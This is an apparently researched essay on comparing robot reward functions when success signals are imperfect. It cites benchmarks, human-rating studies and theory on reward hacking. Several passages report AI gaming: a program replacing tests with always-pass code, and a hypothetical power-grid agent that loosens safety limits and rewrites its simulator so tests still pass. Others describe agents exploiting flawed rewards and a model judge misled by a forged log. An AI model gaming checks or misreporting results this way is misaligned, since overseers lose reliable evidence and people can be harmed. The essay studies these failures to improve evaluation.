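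Flynn tested a remedy that would be easy to copy, which was to spend about a third of the budget rescoring the low-compute simulator's top designs with the reference. This reduced the average excess regret from 0.305 to 0.016. Using only the reference gave 0.034, because the budget then covered fewer designs. Flynn chose and evaluated the fraction on the same data, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. In the cube task, the camera could rank all 80 arms, and a person with a ruler could then check the best few.

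### Test suites for code

In software, a test suite can serve as the sparse success signal. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, and an AI agent has to edit the code to fix each one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that an edit succeeds only if it passes both the tests that show the problem is gone and the tests that show the rest of the program still works. OpenAI warned that tests in the original SWE-bench were often so specific that they could reject correct solutions. The Verified set was meant to reduce this through human screening.

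Screening did not rid SWE-bench Verified of faulty tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so these tests could have accounted for much of the remaining gap.

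Scores have since risen well past that level. By September 2026, the top result recorded by Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* was 97%, and the company had retired the benchmark as saturated. Models must now be passing most of the flawed tests too, possibly from memory, since OpenAI also found that models had trained on the published solutions. A model that reproduces the original fix will pass a test that accepts only that fix. If models are doing this, the correct solutions that the tests reject come mainly from agents that solve the problem in their own way, and this unequal error can reverse a ranking.

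SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had encouraged developers to adopt as a replacement, had similar problems. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

Bad solutions can also pass test suites. The essay *Reward Function Design* illustrates reward hacking with the crudest case, in which a program gets full marks by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. Ordinary patches can fall short as well. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review patches that had passed the automatic tests, covering 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers judged that they would not have merged many of these patches.

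Grading patches by whether a maintainer would merge them can catch both bugs that the tests missed and problems that the tests don't measure, such as working code that would be hard to maintain. But this kind of grading is slow and expensive, and the result depends on the reviewer. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

### A correct check that omits something

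An omission in the success check can change the ranking even if the check never makes a mistake. In the cube task, for example, half of A's successes might damage the cube while none of B's do.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Success rate with an undamaged cube | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Regret against a perfect policy, by the success signal | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Regret against a perfect policy, counting damage | 0.60 | 0.35 |

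B is now clearly better. It overtakes A once more than about 19% of A's successes damage the cube. Better cameras, more test episodes and more training runs would only make the 0.80 more precise.

The behaviour that damages the cube may also be the reason for A's high score. If A's reward includes a bonus for a firm grip, its arm will drop the cube less often and crack it more often. In a search over many rewards with different grip bonuses, the success signal would favour the rewards that produce the hardest squeeze, up to the point where the cube falls apart.

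The formula for checking errors covers this case if $p$ stands for the rate of acceptable successes. A's rate is then 0.40. The signal passes two-thirds of A's unacceptable episodes and none of B's, so an omission has the same effect as a false-pass rate that differs between candidates.

A short inspection would probably reveal this problem. If 19% of A's successes damage the cube, a person who examines 15 of them has about a 96% chance of finding at least one damaged cube. But the person has to think to look for damage, and the damage has to be visible.

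### Human ratings of trained robots

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the paper on the BIRD benchmark, compares automatic scores with human judgements. Two of its authors watched 257 clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how fully each agent completed its task and, on most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table gives the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the automatic score for the same episode.

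| Tasks | Clips | Automatic score | Sparse completion signal? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | Whether the success condition was met | Yes | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | Graded measure, such as distance travelled | No | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | Graded measure of correct contact with a person | No | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | Dense reference reward | No | 0.26 |

Meta-World's success signal, the only sparse one, agreed best with the raters. This doesn't show sparse signals are more accurate in general, because Meta-World's tasks are also the simplest and easiest to judge by eye.

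A low correlation between the raters' marks and the automatic score doesn't show which was wrong. On Assistax, where a robot arm helps a person with tasks such as eating and brushing their teeth, the raters gave higher marks than the automatic score. They often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target, so the score may have been right. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave much lower marks. The reference reward there is higher for a robot that stays upright and moves forward, but the raters didn't regard much of that behaviour as walking.

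Of the 67 HumanoidBench policies, nine scored above 75% on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The developers then wrote two simple scripts to test whether the learning algorithm was causing this. One made the robot hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the weakness is in the reward itself.

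An unnatural gait may be harmless, but a policy can also score well while behaving harmfully. In Assistax, a policy trained to scratch an itch did well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

The HumanoidBench and scratching examples all concern dense rewards, so they don't show that a completion signal would have passed the same behaviour. However, the study's raters gave 75 clips high marks for completion, and 11 of those (15%) got low marks for naturalness. A completion check that matched their ratings perfectly would still have passed these 11 clips. The exact share is uncertain because there were only two raters, and both knew the study's purpose.

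### When a proxy can be hacked

Since a success signal is an imperfect stand-in for what the designer wants, it would help to know when an imperfect stand-in is safe. Skalse and colleagues give a strict answer. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, a change of policy can improve one return and reduce the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

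The main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Roughly, a proxy can leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any single thing it includes.

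This tolerance disappears when the robot can act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every stochastic policy is possible, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't remove this restriction.

In the cube task, adding a policy that succeeds only some of the time can make the success signal hackable. Suppose the arm has only three policies, which are to always hold the cube safely, always hold it and crack it, or always fail. The signal scores these 1, 1 and 0, while the designer values them at 1, 0 and 0. There are ties, but no pair is ranked in opposite orders, so the signal is unhackable. If a fourth policy holds the cube safely 65% of the time and otherwise fails, the signal scores it below always cracking the cube (0.65 against 1), but the designer values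 it more (0.65 against 0), so the signal becomes hackable.

A designer who uses the signal only to choose among trained arms is in a better position, because the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, some imperfect but informative proxy is unhackable. But a given success signal may not be such a proxy. The cube signal, for example, is hackable even with only candidates A and B if half of A's successes damage the cube.

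Hackability is an imperfect test of whether a signal leads to a good choice of arm. With 80 arms there are 3,160 pairs, and a single reversed pair among the worst arms makes the signal hackable without affecting which arm wins. An unhackable signal can also lead to a bad choice through a tie. In the example with three behaviours, the signal was unhackable but scored the safe arm and the one that cracks the cube equally.

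Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) raises a similar objection and argues that a definition should count hacking only when the true reward falls below a threshold. If the threshold for acceptable success were 0.50, A's 0.40 would count as hacking. At 0.30 it wouldn't, although B would still be the better choice.

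### More capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the classic experiments on whether stronger agents exploit a flawed reward more. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents of different strengths on each flawed reward and scored them by the true one. Most of the agents differed in neural network size, and some in training time or in how finely they could observe and act.

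In five of the nine cases, agents trained on the flawed reward ended up with low true reward, and stronger agents often did worse than weaker ones. In four of the five, the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones kept the merging cars stopped on the ramp, which let the more numerous cars on the motorway drive faster.

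In most of the cases, the true and flawed rewards were positively correlated, even in agents that exploited the difference between them. BIRD's correlation of 0.78 on Meta-World therefore does not guarantee that the success condition would remain a good guide under strong optimization.

Later evidence on capability is consistent with this but weak. Flynn compared two Anthropic language models and found that designs from the stronger one, Opus 4.5, had 0.053 higher regret than those from Haiku 4.5 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.105).

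Pan and colleagues trained all their agents on the flawed measure. Agents in a comparison of candidate rewards usually don't train on the success signal, so a stronger learner will get better at exploiting flaws in its candidate reward, but not specifically at exploiting flaws in the success signal. The exception is the sparse baseline, which does train on the success signal, so the 2022 results apply to it in full.

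### Selecting with the signal without training on it

Selection puts much less optimization pressure on the success signal than training does. Picking one of 80 candidates uses at most $\log_2 80 \approx 6.3$ bits from the signal, and five rounds of picking the best of 16 use at most 20. Training on 100,000 episodes, each marked pass or fail, could use up to 100,000 bits. An exploit that takes a long sequence of precise steps is therefore unlikely to arise from selection alone. But picking one of 80 can still find a flaw that one candidate in 50 has by chance, because that takes only about 5.6 bits.

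Flynn's experiments tested pure selection by having a language model propose several designs independently and a low-compute simulator pick the best. With more proposals, regret fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Haiku 4.5 and barely changed for Opus 4.5, from 0.880 to 0.885. Regret clearly rose with more searching only when the model saw the simulator's scores and revised its designs. Selection was still hardly safe, because regret was high from the start.

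Eureka and many of its successors fall between these two cases. The language model receives the success rates of earlier candidates, so it can learn which kinds of reward lead to passes, including false passes, even if no agent trains on the success signal.

The most pessimistic theory concerns agents with almost unlimited ability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a fixed proxy $\hat{r}$ for the designer's real preferences $r^{*}$. To keep the outcome above a safety threshold $V^{\dagger}$, the proxy has to contain a minimum amount of information about those preferences:

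$$I(r^{*};\hat{r}) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\, d_{\text{KL}}\big(V^{\dagger} \,\|\, q\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. The number $q$ is slightly above the expected value when such an agent maximizes a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. If $V^{\dagger}$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. With those values, if $p_{\text{att}}$ is at most one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

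The paper illustrates the danger with a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could forbid each trick once it was known, but could not list them all in advance.

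The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. An extension in the same paper allows groups of outcomes to share a value, and the bound keeps the same form. For an arm that can do little more than move a cube around a table, there are few outcomes to distinguish, so the bound could be small.

The theorem also doesn't cover selection among a few dozen trained arms, because that is far from maximizing the signal over every possible policy. A more encouraging theorem in the paper shows that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on an uninformed choice if the optimization is weak enough. It models weak optimization as optimization with a penalty for moving away from a default policy, which is similar to selecting from a small set but not identical.

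The pessimistic result is more relevant to the candidate reward, since the agent trains on it. If the candidate and the success signal omit the same thing, the comparison won't reveal the omission. Even then, the agent trained on the candidate usually stops learning before anyone uses it, and the paper leaves open when such frozen systems are safe.

### The case for a sparse signal

BIRD's developers describe reward design as a trade-off between ease of learning and fit to the designer's goal. A designer who uses the completion signal only to compare reward functions avoids this trade-off, because no agent has to learn from the signal. This is the best argument for the method, and it holds no matter how badly the sparse baseline performs.

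A completion signal also gives no credit for partial progress, which removes many opportunities for exploitation. The simulated cyclist that rode in circles would have scored zero if the signal required it to reach the goal. If success meant reaching the end of a track, the humanoid that rocked in place would also have scored zero, but the humanoid that hopped backwards would have passed, because the signal doesn't depend on how the robot gets there. This is a fault only if the designer cares about the gait.

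For many tasks, such as putting a peg in a hole, only the result matters and it is easy to check. Flynn names theorem proving and code with unit tests as areas where a checker directly evaluates the goal. Experience with SWE-bench Verified suggests that this overstates what unit tests can check. It is more accurate for formal proofs, where a program verifies every step.

When it matters how a task is completed, the designer can often add a condition to the success check. *ManiSkill-HAB* already caps the robot's total collision force in some household tasks. In the cube example, a limit on grip force would reduce A's success rate to 0.40, as long as it separated the damaging grips from the safe ones, and B would win. But each new condition adds its own checking errors, and the designer has to think of it first. Anticipating the necessary conditions is realistic for one cube on one table, but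 much less so for a robot that touches patients or an agent that runs a power grid.

Research that relies on a success signal is subject to this restriction, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for ORSO. Booth and colleagues studied reward overfitting in a world where the number of steps without hunger fully measures performance on the task, so their study does not estimate the further error that arises when the measure of success is wrong.

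## Comparing rewards when no success signal can be trusted

If nobody has thought to check the cube for cracks, the success rate wrongly ranks A above B. A designer who suspects that the success signal leaves something out, but can't say what, needs other evidence. People can rank recordings of the robot's behaviour, or a model can judge them instead. The designer can also calculate how well each candidate would do under several possible goals.

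### Asking people to rank behaviour

It is often easier to recognize good behaviour than to define it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use this to check a candidate reward without training an agent on it. A person compares pairs of recorded trajectories and decides which is better, or that they are equally good. The designer then computes the return that the candidate reward gives each trajectory and counts how often the two orders agree. The result is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

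$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the returns and the person's ranking put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only in their returns, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. These counts define a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that allows for ties.

Suppose a person ranks four recordings of the arm in the order shown below. Candidate A's reward includes a bonus for a firm grip. Candidate D is new, and its reward gives a bonus for every lift and penalizes a hard grip. The table shows each recording's return.

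| Recording, best first | Success signal | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the cube unharmed | 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Lifts the cube repeatedly without holding it | 0 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Never touches the cube | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds the cube but cracks it | 1 | 12 | 8 | −5 |
| **Coefficient** | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Four recordings make six pairs. The success signal agrees with the person on the order of two pairs, disagrees on two and ties two, so its coefficient is zero. B's reward agrees with the person on four pairs and disagrees on two, so its coefficient is $(4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$.

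D has the highest coefficient but would be a bad choice. It gives its highest return to lifting the cube over and over, so an agent that learned well would never complete the task. B gives its highest return to the right behaviour. The coefficient counts every pair equally, but the outcome of training depends mostly on which behaviour gets the highest return, so a designer should also check which recording that is.

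Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states and no time limit cuts them off. The condition on starting states avoids the problem Gleave and colleagues had when they correlated returns across different starting positions.

The recordings have to be varied, because if none of them shows a cracked cube, we can't tell from them whether a reward function favours cracking it. Muslimani and colleagues suggest recording agents partly trained on different reward functions. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, coefficients computed from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200, but a robot arm can go wrong in many more ways, so it may need more than 12.

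### Two studies with practitioners

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a four-by-four Hungry-Thirsty world. They all saw the same ranking of 12 trajectories, which they understood to come from a domain expert. With no other help, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and to 95% when they saw a plot of the two rankings as well. The researchers determined which reward was better by training agents with three learning algorithms and many settings, and scoring them by the number of steps without hunger.

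The expert's ranking came from the same count of steps without hunger. The study therefore shows that a coefficient computed from the task metric helps people predict results on that metric, but not how well the coefficient works with a real person's preferences.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used human judgements in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. One author compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game where a spacecraft must land between two flags. Another 11 practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match those preferences. After each change, both groups of practitioners could see the return of every clip, and one group also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

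Agents trained on the final rewards of the six people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five people who didn't see it. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). Agents trained on the game's own reward landed 100% of the time. Tuning was also slow. People changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

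Both studies evaluate the coefficient by task performance, so they test it only where a success measure already exists. This is a sensible first test, but it can't show whether the coefficient would detect a requirement that the success measure omits. If people's rankings led to a reward that protected the cube but produced slightly fewer successful holds, the result would count as a failure in this kind of study.

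An experiment with the racing game Gran Turismo 7 comes closer to a goal that is hard to specify, because no single success signal defines aggressive or timid driving. Muslimani and colleagues trained reward models to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient, using preferences for one style or the other. The aggressive agents collided, left the track and tried to overtake more often than the timid ones. However, the researchers derived the preferences from measures such as collisions and overtaking attempts, and evaluated the agents largely by the same measures.

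### Letting a model judge the recordings

People can't watch every agent in a search over 80 candidate reward functions, but a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can evaluate them at much lower cost. Lee and colleagues' system, RDA, uses such a model to split the instruction into subtasks and score each subtask between 0 and 1, based on several episodes from each trained agent. The reward function with the highest average score becomes the starting point for the next round.

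One task requires a humanoid to stand behind a package and push it to a target. An early agent always delivered the package but leaned on it with its torso. The model scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5, then rewrote the reward so that forward movement counted only while both hands touched the package. Alignment, a rating of how well the behaviour matched the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search. Eureka, which uses numerical results without video, reached an alignment of 0.28 on the same task, with agents that threw the package.

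Over four humanoid tasks, RDA's average alignment was 0.70 and Eureka's was 0.47. RDA's success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's, so a comparison by task completion would have narrowly favoured Eureka. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the systems were close, with alignment of 0.95 for RDA and 0.87 for Eureka.

These alignment figures come from GPT-4.1, which rated the final videos. GPT-5, another vision-language model, judged the candidates during the search, so the two could easily miss the same things. RDA also had the advantage of selecting candidates by a measure similar to the final one. The difference on the package task is still convincing, because anyone watching can tell whether the package is thrown or pushed.

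*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* isolates the effect of the judge by comparing ERA-U and ERA-S, two versions of RDA with the same five additions that differ only in how they rank candidates. ERA-U uses the vision-language model's rating of task completion, while ERA-S uses the benchmark's reference reward or, on Meta-World, the success condition. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second in the overall ranking of methods on 21 tasks.

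Replacing the reference reward with a model judge therefore worsened the results, but ERA-U still did well without access to the score during a search. Its design did depend partly on the score, because the developers chose its five additions by comparing success rates on four Meta-World tasks. The top two methods stayed in the same order when the developers left those tasks out. The ranking is also based on benchmark scores, and neither method consistently produced natural, successful behaviour on the assistive and humanoid tasks.

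The judge's ratings were least accurate for high-scoring policies, differing from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, almost double the difference for weaker policies. The human raters' average difference stayed near 0.23 for strong and weak policies alike. A model judge might therefore easily reject C but have difficulty separating A from B.

### What a recording leaves out

A video can show that a gripper has closed on a cube, but not how hard it is squeezing. In the scratching task from the previous section, the dangerous force on the patient's arm was equally hard to see. Speed is also hard to judge, especially when the robot moves strangely. Sometimes the camera is in the wrong place. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that its model judge scored clips in which the relevant outcome was hidden, and that people discovered the problem only when they inspected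 the clips.

Brief events can also fall between frames. The judge in that study saw 20 evenly spaced frames per episode, or about one a second for the 20-second cube task. A two-second hold would appear in one or two frames, but so could a 1.1-second hold.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell if a robot had succeeded at its task, using recordings of 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. Models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on physical contact. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to answer that the robot had succeeded, and more reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the relevant area improved the best model by about two percentage points.

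Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so it determines the sum of the two error rates in the previous section's formula. At a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the miss rate and the false-pass rate add up to 0.46. If both rates are the same for every candidate, the gap of 0.15 between A and B shrinks to 0.08 at that accuracy and to 0.03 at 0.60. Newer models may do better, but they can't detect a force from video if it left no visible trace.

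Judges also miss visible faults. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared human evaluators' preferences with the scores three models gave to robot videos. The models' rankings matched the evaluators' on 72% to 77% of pairs for pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% for tasks with tools. In one example, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting the bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but all three models' scores rose throughout.

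One remedy is to give the judge sensor readings along with the video. ERA-U does this, and RDA's judge used numerical contact readings to detect that the humanoid wasn't using its hands properly. But text can also mislead a judge. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) describes a model that correctly judged that a robot had failed to pass a pen from one hand to the other. When the researchers added a false log entry stating that the task was complete, the model reversed its verdict on the same frames. The readings should therefore come straight from the sensors, not from the program that controls the robot.

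### Treating the written reward as evidence

A third approach treats the true goal as unknown and compares candidate rewards across several possible goals. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a written reward is evidence about what the designer wants, and that its meaning depends on where the designer tested it.

In their example, a robot crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer's reward has no penalty for lava because the test maps contained no lava. Any penalty would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so its absence doesn't show whether the designer minds lava. The robot should treat the penalty as unknown.

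In mathematical terms, let $\hat{r}$ be the written reward, $r^{*}$ the true one and $M$ the environment in which the designer worked. Let $V(\hat{r}, r^{*})$ be how well an agent that follows $\hat{r}$ does in $M$ when judged by $r^{*}$. Then

$$P(r^{*} \mid \hat{r}, M) \;\propto\; P(r^{*})\,\frac{e^{\beta V(\hat{r},\, r^{*})}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\beta V(r',\, r^{*})}}$$

$P(r^{*})$ is the probability of each possible goal before seeing the written reward. The sum runs over all the rewards the designer could have written. $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer picks a reward that works well.

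Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this distribution to plan a robot's route, but a designer can also use it to compare candidate rewards. The designer computes each candidate's regret under every possible goal, then takes either the average, weighted by the probability of each goal, or the largest value.

Suppose the cube task has two possible goals, equally likely at first. Either only the hold matters, or the cube must also stay undamaged. The designer chose a success signal that checks only the hold over one that also checks for damage. The same reasoning applies even though the signal selects an arm instead of training one.

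If the designer worked with fragile cubes, the hold-only signal would have selected A and the other would have selected B. When only the hold matters, these arms are worth 0.80 and 0.65. With $\beta = 10$, the designer would then write the hold-only signal with probability

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{6.5}} \approx 0.82$$

When damage matters too, the arms are worth 0.40 and 0.65, and the designer chooses the hold-only signal with probability only 0.076. After seeing that signal, we should therefore put the probability that damage matters at $0.076/(0.076+0.82) \approx 0.085$. If the designer worked only with unbreakable cubes, both signals would have selected the same arm, so the choice between them would be no evidence about whether damage matters, and the probability would stay at 0.50.

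The table gives the regrets on fragile cubes, measured against a perfect policy.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hold matters | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Damage matters too | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Average, if the designer worked with fragile cubes | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Average, if the designer worked with unbreakable cubes | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Worst case | 0.60 | 0.35 |

With the same written signal, A is therefore better in one case and B in the other. B has lower average regret than A whenever the probability that damage matters is above 37.5%, and lower worst-case regret however small that probability is.

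Regret is a better basis for comparing worst cases than raw scores. Adding 1 to every score under the second goal doesn't change what that goal requires, but it makes A win on raw scores instead of B, because A's lowest score across the two goals becomes 0.80 and B's becomes 0.65. The regrets stay the same because the best possible score also rises by 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem in their planning method and solved it by comparing each route with a reference. Regret still depends on a choice of scale, because the designer has to decide how bad a cracked cube is compared with a failed hold. If the designer counts regret under the second goal at a quarter of its value, A's worst case is 0.20 and A wins.

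The method also can't find a goal that nobody included among the possibilities, so it will miss cracked cubes if they aren't on the list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it only in small grid worlds, with rewards that were weighted sums of features. They note that a robot planning for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach, optimizing for the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. The designer has to specify that correlation in advance, which is difficult when the true reward is unknown.

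### Choosing where to test next

A reward gives little evidence of what its designer wants in situations the designer never considered, so it helps to show the designer informative situations early. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a system that does this for a simulated car changing lanes. After each version of the reward, the system estimates which new road layout would most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. The designer then revises the reward to work on that layout.

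With simulated designers, whose true reward was known, choosing layouts this way led to lower regret than choosing them at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful layouts looked easy, such as a fairly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash.

He and Dragan also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. They had no true reward to measure regret against, so they counted violations of seven written rules, such as no collisions and no driving off the road. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations when the system chose the layouts. The system also found failures that broke none of the seven rules, including several in which the car narrowly missed another, so a success signal based on those rules would have missed them.

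Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead of uncertainty. Their method learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations, and it asks for the next demonstration in the environment $T$ that solves

$$\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\max_{\pi'} J_{r,T}(\pi') - J_{r,T}(\pi)\Big]$$

$J_{r,T}(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$ in environment $T$, and the expectation is over the current beliefs about the reward. The method looks for the environment where even the policy that best compromises between the possible rewards has high regret.

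For the cube, suppose A and B are the only policies available and the two goals are equally likely. With unbreakable cubes, A is better under both goals, so choosing it has no regret. With fragile cubes, choosing A has a regret of 0.25 if damage matters, and choosing B has a regret of 0.15 if it doesn't. B has the lower average regret, 0.075. If the cube is out of reach, both policies always fail and the regret is zero. The method therefore selects fragile cubes, the only test in which the designer's answer would change the choice between A and B.

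### A practical order of work

These methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system that first discards candidate rewards whose alignment coefficient is low on stored preferences. It trains agents on the rest, has a vision-language model compare them in pairs, and asks a person for feedback on the best one. A designer with a usable but incomplete success signal could work in a similar order:

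1. **Keep the success signal as one test.** It is cheap, and an arm that never holds the cube is no use however gently it moves. Use it to remove candidates like C, not to decide between A and B.
2. **Add a separate check for each known side effect**, such as peak grip force, damage to the cube and collisions with the table. Measure these with sensors wherever a camera can't show them. Keeping each result separate makes it clear why a candidate did badly.
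3. **Have people review the best few candidates** without knowing which reward produced which arm. They should see some random episodes as well as those in which the success signal and a model judge disagree, because the two may also agree on a wrong answer. At least two people should take part. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the correlation between the two raters was 0.83 on whether an agent had completed its task, but only 0.54 on whether its behaviour looked natural.
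4. **Report where the measures disagree.** If the reviewers find a new fault, turn it into a check and rescore every candidate.

The report would state that arm A holds the cube more often than arm B (0.80 against 0.65), but that B more often holds it without damage (0.65 against 0.40). Averaging each arm's two rates would give 0.60 for A and 0.65 for B, which looks like a near tie and hides the reason to prefer either one.
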